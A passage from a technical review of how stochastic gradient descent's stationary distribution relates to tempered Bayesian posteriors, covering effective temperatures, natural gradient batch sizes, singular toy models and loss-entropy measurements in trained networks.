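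The same correction applies to Langevin samplers. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) shows that Langevin dynamics with step size η on a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature h has an average excess loss of τ/(2 − ηh) instead of τ/2, where τ is the temperature that sets the noise level. Its effective temperature is therefore higher than τ by the same factor, 1/(1 − ηh/2). If SGD and a Langevin sampler use the same step size on the same loss, the correction cancels from the ratio of their effective temperatures in each direction.

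### Random curvature and flat directions

Even the discrete formula treats the curvature as fixed, although each batch has a slightly different Hessian as well as a different gradient. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, included this in a one-dimensional model. If the batch curvature has mean h and variance Γ, the temperature becomes

T = nηc/(2B) × 1/(1 − ηh/2 − ηΓ/(2h)).

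The new term is largest in flat directions because h is in its denominator. When ηΓ exceeds h(2 − ηh), the variance grows exponentially and no stationary distribution exists, even though the continuous theory may still predict one.

SGD also takes longer to reach its stationary distribution in flat directions. In a direction of curvature h, the influence of the starting point fades over roughly 1/(ηh) steps, which is ten million for η = 0.1 and h = 10⁻⁶. If SGD starts at the minimum and the curvature is fixed, the temperature after t small steps is a fraction 1 − e^{−2ηht} of its stationary value. Ignashin and colleagues found this pattern in vision and language models, where the variance stayed bounded along steep eigenvectors of the Hessian but kept growing with the number of steps along nearly flat ones. If some curvatures are exactly zero, the quadratic theory has no stationary distribution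 in those directions and assigns them no temperature.

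## Natural gradient descent and the batch size that gives temperature one

Plain SGD has a different temperature in each direction, but all of them scale with ηn/B, so a larger batch lowers them all by the same factor. Samuel Smith and Quoc Le looked for the batch size at which a network generalises best. They later worked with two colleagues on natural gradient descent, a modified algorithm that can have the same temperature in every direction, so a single batch size can set that temperature to 1.

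### The evidence for a minimum

Smith and Le (2017), in *Understanding Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the first version of their paper on the Bayesian perspective, borrow a criterion from Bayesian model comparison. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over the prior. Let S(w) be the total training loss plus the prior's penalty, s_i the eigenvalues of its Hessian at a minimum w*, and κ the inverse variance of a Gaussian prior. A Gaussian approximation around the minimum gives

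log evidence ≈ −S(w*) − ½ Σ log(s_i/κ).

The first term favours deep minima and the sum favours wide ones. Rescaling the parameters multiplies s_i and κ by the same factor, so the evidence, unlike curvature alone, does not depend on the parameterisation.

Smith and Le computed the evidence for logistic regression with 200 inputs and 200 training examples. With random labels, the model could memorise them, but its evidence stayed below that of random guessing at every regularisation strength. With informative labels, its evidence exceeded that of random guessing over a range of strengths and peaked at the strength with the lowest test cross-entropy.

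At temperature 1, a Langevin process visits each basin with probability proportional to the evidence for its minimum. Raising the temperature weakens only the depth term, so T = 1 gives the Bayesian balance between depth and width. Smith and Le therefore expect test accuracy to peak at an intermediate batch size. They can't predict its value because their noise scale, η(n/B − 1) in its exact form, leaves out the noise variance. They do predict that the best batch size is proportional to η, n and, with momentum m, 1/(1 − m).

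### Where the best batch size fell

Smith and Le tested this on their network with 800 hidden units, trained without regularisation on MNIST handwritten digits. With 1,000 training images, η = 1 and m = 0.9, batches of 30 gave clearly higher test accuracy than the full batch. The network could not train with batches smaller than about 10, and test accuracy after 10,000 steps peaked between that size and the full batch. At B = 30 the noise scale, including momentum, is about 320. The trace temperature would be 1 there if the noise variance averaged about 0.006 per parameter, but the paper does not report this variance.

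The proportionality to η described earlier comes from runs of 10,000/η steps. For the proportionality to n, the experiments used η = 1 and averaged five runs of 10,000 steps at each size. The advantage of the best batch size over larger ones shrank as n grew. The error bars extend to the next batch size tried, so the proportionality is only as precise as the spacing between batch sizes.

The number of passes through the data is a confound in both experiments. It is steps × B/n, which here equals 10,000 × B/(ηn), so fixing the noise scale also fixes the number of passes, and either could explain the peak. The momentum experiment separates the two explanations better. With η and the number of steps fixed, the best batch size grew roughly as 1/(1 − m), so the number of passes at the peak also grew, while the noise scale stayed the same.

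Smith and Le also found that a penalty on the squared weights greatly reduced the gap between small-batch and full-batch training, so in this network explicit regularisation could provide much of the benefit of the noise.

Later experiments in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) retuned the learning rate for each batch size. The test accuracy of SGD without momentum was then the same for all small batches and fell for batch sizes above 512. The best learning rate was proportional to B for small batches and constant for large ones. One would expect this if accuracy depends on η/B until the learning rate reaches a ceiling, after which larger batches leave SGD with too little noise.

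*The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) points out that batch normalisation breaks Smith and Le's derivation. Batch normalisation rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, so each example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch.

### How the inverse Fisher matrix equalises the temperatures

The Fisher information matrix of a classifier is

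F(w) = (1/n) Σ E[∇ℓ_i ∇ℓ_iᵀ],

where the expectation is over labels drawn from the model's own predictions for input i, not over the labels in the training set. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by its inverse:

w ← w − η F(w)⁻¹ ĝ(w).

Suppose that F equals the noise covariance C. In a direction where both are c, the algorithm has an effective learning rate of η/c. Plain SGD's temperature there is nηc/(2B), so replacing η by η/c cancels c. Allowing for batches without repeats, the temperature in every direction is

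**T = (ηn/2B)(1 − B/n).**

For small batches, the temperature of natural gradient descent is 1 when **B = ηn/2**. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with n = 200, B = 10 and η = 0.1, plain SGD had temperatures of 1 and 2 in the two directions, while natural gradient descent has a temperature of 0.95 in both, or 1 without the correction for repeats. Rescaling the parameters no longer changes the temperature, because the Fisher matrix F rescales along with the gradients.

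The argument also works for a non-quadratic loss, as long as F is constant. The drift produces a probability flux −ρF⁻¹∇L_n. The noise has covariance (η/B)(1 − B/n)F⁻¹CF⁻¹ per unit time. If C = F, this equals 2τF⁻¹, where τ = (η/2B)(1 − B/n) = T/n, and the noise produces a flux −τF⁻¹∇ρ. The two fluxes cancel when τ∇ρ = −ρ∇L_n, because F⁻¹ is a common factor, so the stationary density is ρ ∝ exp(−nL_n/T).

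If F changes with w, the noise flow has an extra term. Smith and colleagues originally concluded that the stationary density is exp(−nL_n/T) times √det F, the Jeffreys prior, which is a standard default prior that does not depend on the parameterisation. But in one dimension the flows of the simple update cancel when ρ/F is proportional to exp(−nL_n/T), so the factor is F, not √F. In the final version, they thank Yann Ollivier for pointing out errors in the original proof. Both the final version and the workshop abstract limit the claim for minibatch natural gradient descent to the neighbourhood of a local minimum. The final version also adds correction terms to the update to obtain the Jeffreys prior, and these terms do not change the temperature.

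### What the proof assumes

The derivation depends on C = F. Smith and colleagues justify this by assuming that the model's predictions on the training inputs approach the true label distribution. The training labels are then draws from the model's own predictions. The average gradient is zero under those predictions, so the covariance of the gradients equals their second moment, which approaches F as n grows.

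Real training can break the assumption that the gradient noise matches F. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) criticises the common practice of computing F from the training labels, because those labels are not samples from the model's predictions. This mismatch also affects the temperature. If a two-class model has memorised its training labels and gives each of them probability 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to the model's output is 0.01² = 0.0001 for the actual labels, but its average over the model's own predictions is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The noise is then about 1% of what F implies, so the true temperature is about a hundredth of the formula's.

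The error can also go the other way. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) gives the example of estimating a mean with squared loss. F and the Hessian are both the identity, while C is the covariance of the data, even with infinitely many samples. The temperature in each direction is then the formula's value times the variance of the data in that direction.

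Preconditioning with C⁻¹ instead, as Mandt and colleagues proposed, gives equal temperatures without any assumption about the predictions. In Smith and colleagues' original analysis, this multiplies the density by √det C, which can't count as a prior because it depends on the training labels.

The proof also needs F to be positive definite. Otherwise F has no inverse, and the noise could vanish in some directions. By definition a singular model violates this condition at some parameters, so the theorem does not strictly cover neural networks. In practice, Smith and colleagues replace F by F + δI, where δ is a small damping constant. In a direction where F and C both equal f, the effective learning rate becomes η/(f + δ), and for small batches

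T = (ηn/2B) × f/(f + δ).

Damping therefore lowers the temperature most in directions where f is small. With δ = 0.1, the temperature is half its nominal value where f = 0.1 and about 1% of it where f = 0.001. When δ is much larger than every f, the algorithm is plain SGD with learning rate η/δ, and the temperature again differs between directions.

Liu and colleagues solve a case where the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum, because single-example gradients vary only when the parameters are away from it. They define the Fisher matrix from the actual gradients, so it also shrinks near the minimum and its inverse becomes very large. In their solution the temperature is about ηn/2 for nearly any batch size, and even full-batch descent keeps fluctuating. At B = 64, this temperature is more than 60 times what the formula predicts.

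The assumption that η goes to zero turns out to matter least. Liu and colleagues also solve the discrete update for a quadratic loss with the inverse Hessian as the preconditioner, which is the same algorithm when F = H. Their covariance translates into

T = (η/(2 − η)) × (n/B − 1).

Setting T = 1 gives B = ηn/2 exactly. The finite step size raises the temperature and sampling without replacement lowers it, and at this batch size the two effects cancel.

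### Testing the predicted batch size

Smith and colleagues tested the prediction with an ensemble that averaged the outputs of many parameter settings sampled during a single run. If the prior is right, a Bayesian would expect this ensemble to do best at T = 1.

| Model and data | n | η | B for T = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 inputs | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | Spread of samples close to the posterior's |
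| Logistic regression, 64 inputs, 1 relevant | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | Ensemble cross-entropy lowest at T = 1 |
| 40 hidden units, MNIST reduced to 10 features | 1,024 | 1/8 | 64 | Ensemble cross-entropy lowest at B = 64 |
| Same | 4,096 | 1/8 | 256 | Lowest at B = 256 |
| Same | 16,384 | 1/8 | 1,024 | Very flat minimum near T = 1 |
| Convolutional network, 3,490 parameters, MNIST | 8,192 | several | varies | Cross-entropy rises rapidly once T exceeds 1 |

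Another logistic regression experiment used full-batch gradients and added Gaussian noise with covariance 2TF/(ηn), which sets the temperature directly. The ensemble again did best at T = 1, and the curves were very similar to those from minibatch noise. This is good evidence for the formula where its assumptions hold, as they should here because a model of the same form generated the labels and the damping was only 0.0001.

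The evidence from the networks is weaker. Test loss fell steeply as the batch size grew towards ηn/2, then stayed level or rose only slowly. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence that temperatures above 1 raise test loss than that temperatures below 1 do. The damping was also 0.1, so directions with small f were colder than the nominal temperature.

In the convolutional network, changing the learning rate at a fixed temperature made little difference, as predicted. But each run started from weights that SGD had trained on the full MNIST training set, so the runs on smaller subsets began with information from images outside those subsets. The ensembles came from the last 0.2% of 850/η updates, which is 34 updates at η = 0.05. Even without damping, the weights in natural gradient descent stay correlated for about 1/η = 20 updates, so these samples were far from independent. Averaging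 similar networks does little to offset the noise in each, so this correlation would favour low temperatures.

### What carries over to ordinary SGD

For SGD, the batch size that gives T = 1 should be proportional to ηn, as it is for natural gradient descent, but with a different constant. With n = 50,000 and η = 0.1, natural gradient descent reaches T = 1 at B = 2,500. If the gradient noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, SGD would reach it at B = 2,500σ², which is 25 when σ² = 0.01. If the variance differs between directions, no single batch size gives T = 1 in all of them.

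The two optima may have different causes. Smith and Le's peak was in the test accuracy of a single network, which is what ordinary training produces. In the natural gradient experiment with 1,024 images, the test cross-entropy of a single sampled network got worse with every reduction in batch size, and only the ensemble had an optimum. Smith and Le also cite earlier work showing that noise helps most at the start of training, before SGD has settled in a basin, whereas the formula for T describes what happens afterward.

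### Why later work found a best temperature below 1

The best temperature of about 1 conflicts with the cold-posterior effect that *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* reported two years later for deep networks. Several differences in set-up could explain the conflict.

One possible explanation is that the nominal temperature can differ from the actual one. Samplers in the cold-posterior literature usually set the temperature through the noise they inject, as *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes, whereas Smith and colleagues set it through the batch size. With strong damping or memorised labels, a nominal temperature of 1 can give a posterior that is cold in many directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because in logistic regression injected noise also worked best at T = 1.

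The prior may also contribute to the cold-posterior effect. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* suggests that it plays a role, and Smith and colleagues had to add a weight penalty to their networks to get the samples to settle. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, may matter more. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* attributes most of the effect to augmentation and finds near-optimal performance at T = 1. Smith and colleagues trained on fixed sets of images, so n is unambiguous in their experiments.

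The best temperature can also vary between models and datasets when the sampler is accurate. Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, used full-batch gradients and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which corrects step-size errors. They ran copies of the network at many temperatures and let them exchange parameters. The network had three hidden layers, 10,690 parameters and a wide uniform prior, and they tempered only the likelihood. With 50 or 500 MNIST images, the average test loss of the samples was lowest near T = 1, and with 5,000 it was lowest above 1. Smith and colleagues saw a similar but weak shift towards lower temperatures with smaller training sets in their convolutional network.

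Baldock and Marzari then changed the output layer so that the network could not make confident predictions, which kept its loss above 1.46 per example. This network performed best far below T = 1, with no minimum in the range they tried. They attribute this to the network's low capacity to express the likelihood.

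## Small singular models in which SGD does not match the posterior

The quadratic theory assumes that the gradient noise stays fixed as SGD moves around the minimum. Cullen and colleagues describe SGD's equilibrium as a tempered posterior under a similar assumption, that the noise covariance varies slowly with the parameters. In singular models the noise can change a great deal within the region SGD visits, and at some minima it vanishes. One can see the consequences in models with one or two parameters by computing the posterior exactly and comparing it with where SGD goes.

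### When the noise grows with the loss

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and let L be its excess loss above the minimum. Suppose also that the noise variance of a single example's gradient is C = c(L + s), where c and s are constants. The variance at the minimum is then cs, and s is zero if the model can fit every example exactly.

The stationary density ρ follows from the same balance of flows as in Langevin dynamics, except that the noise now carries probability at a rate −(Dρ)′, where D = ηC/(2B). D stays inside the derivative because it depends on w, and the size of each kick depends on where the step starts. The flows cancel when (Dρ)′ = −ρL′, and the solution is

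**ρ ∝ (L + s)^(−1 − 2B/(ηc)).**

This is a power of the loss, whereas a tempered posterior is an exponential of it. To read off a temperature anyway, ask how fast log ρ falls as the loss rises. For a tempered posterior that rate is nβ everywhere. For SGD it is (1 + 2B/(ηc))/(L + s), so

T = n(L + s)/(1 + 2B/(ηc)).

The temperature is proportional to L + s, where s is the irreducible noise. At the minimum, nβ = (1 + 2B/(ηc))/s, which for small steps reduces to the equal-noise formula with σ² = cs. The temperature there goes to zero as s does. At s = 0, the integral of the density L^(−1 − 2B/(ηc)) near the minimum is infinite, so the density can't be normalized, and SGD ends up exactly on the minimum.

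In linear regression with one weight, whether the power law matters depends on the batch size. Let the input x and the label y be independent standard normal variables, and let the loss be ½(y − wx)². The excess loss is L = w²/2 and the variance of the gradient noise is 1 + 2w² = c(L + s), with c = 4 and s = 1/4. With learning rate η = 0.1 and batch size B = 1, SGD's density is proportional to (1 + 2w²)^(−6). At w = 1 this density is 1/729 of its peak, while the tempered posterior with the same shape near the minimum (nβ = 24) is about 1/163,000 of its peak. With B = 10, w rarely gets further than 0.2 from the minimum, and within that range the two densities are hard to tell apart.

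*Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) analysed the case s = 0 in many dimensions, with noise proportional to the loss and equally strong in every direction. The density is again a power of the loss, but it can have a finite integral if the noise is strong and the loss rises in enough directions. If the loss rises quadratically in k directions, the formula above gives a finite integral near the minimum only when 1 + 2B/(ηc) < k/2, so k must be at least 3. With weaker noise, every stationary distribution lies entirely on the set of minima. Wojtowytsch calls the exponential Boltzmann distribution a poor model of SGD's long-run behaviour in this setting.

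### Evidence that the noise follows the loss

For squared loss, we can expect noise proportional to the loss because an example's gradient is its residual times the gradient of the model's output. The squared gradient therefore has the squared residual as a factor, and the squared residual is twice the example's loss. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, assume that these losses are uncorrelated with the output gradients and obtain C ≈ 2L_n H, where L_n is the full loss and H is the Hessian at the minimum. In one direction of curvature h, this gives c = 2h, with s the loss at the minimum, and a density proportional to L_n^(−1 − B/(ηh)).

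They tested the assumption on a network trained to separate even from odd handwritten digits. The exact and approximate noise matrices had similar eigenvalues throughout training, except for extremely small ones. In a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, total noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training. With cross-entropy, the proportionality was less exact and held only in the middle of training. At very small losses the noise fell as the square of the loss, which would lower SGD's effective temperature further near a perfect fit.

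The power law has been tested in a more limited way. Mori and colleagues ran one-parameter regression on 100,000 examples, fitted an exponent to the histogram of SGD's parameters, and found fairly good agreement with 1 + B/η, the prediction for h = 1. Their data were the independent normal variables of the example above, for which the exact exponent is 1 + B/(2η), with s = 1/4 instead of 1/2. When B/η is large, the two densities have nearly the same shape near the minimum and differ mainly in the tails. The fit therefore supports the predicted width better than the predicted tail. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, a 2020 paper that also derives a power law from position-dependent noise, reports that its power law fits the parameters of trained networks well.

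The power law also changes how SGD leaves a minimum. Under Langevin dynamics, the escape rate depends on the difference between the loss at the minimum and at the lowest point of the barrier. Mori and colleagues find that for SGD it depends on the ratio of the two losses. A minimum with zero loss has no noise, so SGD never leaves it, whereas Langevin dynamics eventually would. Mori and colleagues tested the predicted exponent by measuring how long a small network took to reach a given loss. The measurements matched the prediction very well, but this required setting the number of steep directions to 9, when their two rough estimates were 10 and 12.7.

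### Two parameters that enter as a product

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) studies a model that predicts y as uwx, with weights u and w. The loss depends only on the product uw, so its minima form a curve along which one weight grows as the other shrinks. With a flat prior, the posterior spreads along the whole curve and its total mass is infinite.

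SGD behaves differently, and a line of algebra shows why. Let g be the batch gradient with respect to the product uw. The gradient with respect to u is gw and that with respect to w is gu, so one step of SGD gives

u² − w² → (1 − η²g²)(u² − w²).

For small steps, the factor is below one whenever g is not zero. Full-batch gradient descent settles where g = 0, so u² − w² stops changing. Minibatch noise keeps g fluctuating, so u² − w² shrinks until SGD settles where u² = w². Ziyin and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, u² − w² decays exponentially at a rate proportional to η/B. When they replaced the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, the parameters diffused along the curve without settling.

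SGD's stationary distribution thus lies on a set of zero area in the plane, to which any tempered posterior, even one with a proper prior, assigns zero probability. The KL divergence between the two is therefore infinite in both directions at every temperature. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD may be fundamentally unsuitable for approximating a posterior when the model has symmetries like this one. The collapse is exact only in such simple models. In a two-layer ReLU network, which has the same rescaling symmetry, they found that the norms of the two layers became approximately equal.

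More noise can even narrow the stationary distribution of uw, which collapses onto zero when η/B exceeds E[xy]/Var[xy], so the model learns nothing. For y = x plus standard normal noise, with standard normal x, the threshold is η/B = 1/3 (Ziyin and colleagues leave the factor ½ out of the loss). A tempered posterior with a fixed prior would widen as its temperature rose. With small batches, though, the threshold corresponds to a large learning rate, where the continuous approximation is doubtful.

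Label noise also matters in larger models of this type. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) track how strongly a network of multiplied weight matrices has learned each component of its target. Each component's stationary distribution is a single point without label noise and approximately a Boltzmann distribution with it, though their derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target.

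### Toy landscapes with degenerate minima

Label noise doesn't keep SGD moving at every minimum. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines models of the form y ≈ Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs are standard normal and the labels are pure standard normal noise. The excess loss is proportional to Q², so the minima are the points where Q = 0, and the noise covariance is

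C = (1 + 2Q²) ∇Q ∇Qᵀ.

The SGD noise is positive at a minimum where Q crosses zero with nonzero slope, but it vanishes where Q touches zero with zero slope, even though the labels are noisy. Each SGD step moves the parameters along ∇Q by a random amount, so SGD cannot leave a point where Q = 0 and ∇Q = 0.

The post visually compares the distribution of end points from 1,000 or 10,000 SGD runs with plots of the posterior for growing numbers of examples. The runs started from random points and used η = 0.01 and B = 20.

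| Excess loss, up to a constant | Learning coefficients of the minima | Posterior for large n | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Concentrates at w₀ | Nearly every run moved to w₀ |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | 1/6 at w₀, 1/4 at −w₀ | Concentrates at w₀ | No run left the basin of −w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Concentrates at the origin | Runs moved slowly along the line towards the origin |
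| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line, 1/4 at the origin with an extra logarithm | Concentrates slowly at the origin | Runs stuck to the line wherever they reached it |

In the first landscape, SGD and the posterior favour the same minimum, but probably for different reasons. With w₀ = 1.8, the curvature h at the sharp minimum is (2w₀)⁴ ≈ 168, so the learning rate times the curvature, ηh, is about 1.7. This is close to 2, the value at which SGD diverges from a quadratic minimum. The gradient printed in the post has an extra factor of 2, which would put ηh beyond that limit. The escape rate depended strongly on the learning rate and the curvature but only weakly on the batch size. If a temperature proportional to η/B had driven the escapes, batch size would have mattered as much as learning rate. The results fit better with SGD escaping because its steps were large relative to the width of the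 valley.

In the third landscape, the noise on the line w₁ = 0 points across the line and has variance w₂⁴, which is also the curvature in that direction. SGD's variance across the line is therefore η/(2B) everywhere, as in the quadratic theory with C = H, and the temperature that matches SGD at a given point is nηw₂⁴/(2B). With n = 5,000, this temperature is 1.25 at w₂ = 1 and 0.08 at w₂ = 0.5, and it goes to zero at the origin. The loss also slopes in the w₂ direction whenever w₁ is not zero, so fluctuations across the line produce an average drift of about −(η/B)w₂³ towards the origin. The drift weakens as SGD gets closer, which agrees with the slowdown the post reports.

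In the fourth landscape, Q is quadratic in w₁, so ∇Q is zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 0. Near the line, the noise in w₁ is proportional to w₁. In the continuous approximation, w₁ shrinks towards zero before w₂ has moved far, so where a run ends up depends on where it started. The post suggests that runs slightly off the line might escape eventually, but by this argument most would stay near it however long training lasted.

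The posterior also favors the origin less strongly here than the post implies. The origin and the line both have a learning coefficient of 1/4, although the post describes the origin as more degenerate because of its learning coefficient. The origin differs only in its higher multiplicity, which produces the extra logarithm in the volume of near-optimal parameters. The posterior's mass along the line is roughly proportional to 1/|w₂| down to |w₂| ≈ n^(−1/8), which is still about 0.34 at n = 5,000.

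### A Gaussian mixture

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* also has a singular example, a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, one centred at 0 with weight 1 − a and the other at b with weight a. If a = 0 or b = 0, the other parameter has no effect. The data are 200 draws from a model with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. The tutorial computed the posterior on a grid, with a flat prior, and ran SGD for 300,000 steps with η = 0.1 and B = 10.

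| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood point | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Posterior mean | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| SGD mean | 0.31 | 0.20 |

SGD's mean is much closer to the posterior mean than to the maximum-likelihood point, where the quadratic theory would centre SGD's distribution. The tutorial located the maximum-likelihood point by running gradient descent for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which may not have converged along a nearly flat valley. Even so, SGD did not stay near the point that gradient descent reached.

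SGD and the posterior have similar means but very different shapes. When b is small, the likelihood depends mostly on the mixture's mean, ab, so the model is nearly the product model. The posterior stretches along the valley where ab is constant, with a standard deviation in a of roughly 0.25. SGD's standard deviation in a, computed from the covariance along its path, is about 0.04. The long axis of the cloud of SGD iterates lies at 57.1° to the a axis, and the direction in which ab changes fastest at SGD's mean, (b, a), lies at 57.0°, so SGD spreads mostly across the valley. The variance along this axis is 0.0045, close to the 0.0048 that the quadratic theory gives for that direction when C = H and batches contain no repeats.

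As in the regular example, each direction's temperature equals its noise variance. Near SGD's mean, this variance is about a² + b² = 0.13 across the valley and almost zero along it, so the trace temperature is about 0.07. Minibatch noise also plausibly explains the location of SGD's mean without involving a posterior. As in the product model, the noise shrinks a² − b², which is 0.21 at the maximum-likelihood point and 0.05 at SGD's mean.

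### Langevin noise on the same minima

Noise with the same strength at every point and in every direction has the opposite effect on a degenerate minimum. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies the large-nβ limit of a Langevin process started on the minimum set of a loss. It divides this set into strata, each made up of points with the same local learning coefficient and multiplicity.

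A two-parameter loss, x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂), shows the mechanism. Its minima are the two coordinate axes. On the x₁ axis the process fluctuates rapidly in x₂, within a valley whose width is proportional to |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂). Since the valley is wider near the origin, there are more low-loss positions there, and averaging over the fast motion leaves a drift towards it,

dx₁ = −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dW,

in rescaled time. The pull becomes infinitely strong as x₁ approaches zero, and the process reaches the origin. If k₁ > k₂, it then continues along the x₂ axis, which has the smaller learning coefficient. If k₁ = k₂, it stops at the origin.

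For general losses, Larsson proves that the Dirichlet forms that characterise the process converge, after rescaling, to limits that define a separate random motion on each stratum. This motion can leave its stratum only by reaching a more singular one or by leaving the region under study. Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to these motions, nor that they join into a single process. The results require a real-analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and they don't extend immediately to noise that differs between directions. They suggest why SGLD would favour singular solutions, but applying them to SGD requires assuming equal noise in all directions, which fails in the toy landscapes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether the geometry of singular models also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

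In the fourth toy landscape, the loss away from the origin is approximately w₁⁴w₂⁴, so the valley's width is proportional to 1/|w₂|. Under Larsson's heuristic, a Langevin process therefore reaches the origin and stops. SGD instead stays on the line along the bottom of the valley because it has no noise there.

The post's simulations are too short to show this difference on their own. They run for 5,000 steps at η = 0.01, or 50 units of time. In that time, a Langevin sampler at the ordinary posterior's temperature for n = 5,000 (τ = 1/5,000) would typically diffuse only √(2 × 50/5,000) ≈ 0.14 along the line, so it would also look stuck.

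## Temperature measured from the loss and entropy of trained networks

The temperatures so far came from formulas that take the gradient noise as an input. One can also estimate the temperature from the weights that SGD visits once it settles, using only their average training loss and a measure of how widely they spread. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) did this in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* for convolutional networks trained on small photographs.

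### Temperature as the slope of loss against entropy

Let q be a distribution over weights, U its average training loss and S its entropy, −E[log q], which is larger the more widely q spreads. In physics, a system held at temperature τ settles where its free energy, U − τS, is smallest. Langevin dynamics does the same. If p is its stationary distribution, exp(−L_n/τ)/Z with Z the normalising constant, then

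U − τS = τ KL(q‖p) − τ log Z.

Since Z does not depend on q, the free energy is smallest when q = p.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that SGD at a fixed learning rate also minimises U − τS, for some τ that rises with the learning rate. To test this, they train a network at many learning rates and record U and S once each run has settled. For each learning rate they then look for a τ at which that run has the lowest free energy of all the runs. At that τ, a small change in η changes U by τ times the change in S, so

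**τ = dU/dS.**

This is a measurement because it uses neither η/B nor the noise variance, and because the search for τ can fail. If the curve of loss against entropy bends downwards at some learning rate, no τ makes the run at that learning rate minimize the free energy.

The test compares SGD runs only with each other, so passing it does not make q equal to p. In the quadratic theory, U exceeds its minimum by η Tr(C)/(4B), and S is (d/2) log η plus a constant, because the covariance of the weights is proportional to η. The slope is therefore

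dU/dS = η Tr(C)/(2Bd),

which is the trace temperature divided by n, whatever the shape of C. SGD with very unequal noise would pass the test perfectly and still be far from every tempered posterior. The agreement is no coincidence. Mandt and colleagues looked for the learning rate that minimises KL(q‖p) at a given temperature, and by the identity above this is also the one with the lowest free energy.

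Measurements of loss and entropy also can't detect motion within the stationary state. The conference abstract *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* describes persistent currents in SGD's stationary state, so the weights keep circulating, which they would not do at equilibrium. The shape of the stationary distribution depends on whether batches are drawn with replacement. The abstract proposes running a "thermalized" version of SGD after ordinary training to reach an equilibrium that can serve as a posterior.

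The slope dU/dS has one advantage over the excess loss as a measure of temperature. If SGD sampled a tempered posterior, the slope would equal τ even in a singular model, without requiring the learning coefficient λ.

### Estimating the entropy

Normalisation layers complicate experiments on the learning rate η. They make a network's output independent of the length of the weight vector w in the layers before them, but the length still affects training because the direction of w changes at an effective learning rate of η/|w|². Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore made all the trained weights scale-invariant, froze the last layer, and projected the weights back onto a sphere of radius 1 after every step. A learning rate of 0.001 in their experiments corresponds to 0.1 for a network whose weight vector has length 10. They used a batch size of 128, tested 28 learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 1,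 and trained for up to 1.6 million steps.

The average loss is easy to record, but an accurate entropy would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead took windows of N = 1,000 weight vectors along the training path, linked each vector to its 50 nearest neighbours, and added up the lengths of the links to get a total ℓ. Their estimate, up to a constant that drops out of the slope, is

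S = d log ℓ − (d − 1) log N.

With N fixed, this entropy estimate is d times the logarithm of the average distance between neighbouring weight vectors. It tracks the true entropy if the distribution keeps its shape as it widens. If some directions widen more than others, the widest ones dominate the distances, even though all directions contribute equally to the true entropy.

Correlation along the SGD path can also bias the measured temperature. If the nearest neighbours are points that SGD visited in quick succession, before the weights had time to spread out, their distances grow in proportion to η instead of √η. The estimated entropy then rises twice as fast with log η, and the measured temperature is half its true value.

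The same group's follow-up, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, offers a check on a similar nearest-neighbour estimate. With weight decay γ and no projection, their theory predicts

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log γ = (d − 1)/2.

After smoothing, the measured entropies satisfied this relation to within 3% for ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. For a small ConvNet with four plain convolutional layers, the largest errors were 18% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes instead of 10. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because it tests only the length of the weights. The total entropy is the entropy of the weights' direction plus (d − 1) times the logarithm of their length. In the theory, the directional entropy depends only on the product ηγ, so it cancels from the difference. An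 estimator could therefore badly misjudge the spread of directions and still satisfy the relation.

### Networks that cannot fit their training data

In this work, an underparameterised network is one that can't fit every training example. For the ConvNet of width 8 on CIFAR-10, loss and entropy both rose steadily with the learning rate until they approached the values for weights drawn uniformly from the sphere. Both had settled by the end of training at all but the smallest learning rates. The curve of loss against entropy was convex, so the temperature was well defined, and it increased smoothly with the learning rate. The other underparameterised networks behaved in the same way.

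| Network and data | Width, under / over | Learning rates with a fitted temperature, under | The same, over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 / 64 | 0.00018 to 0.010 | 0.0010 to 0.0052 |
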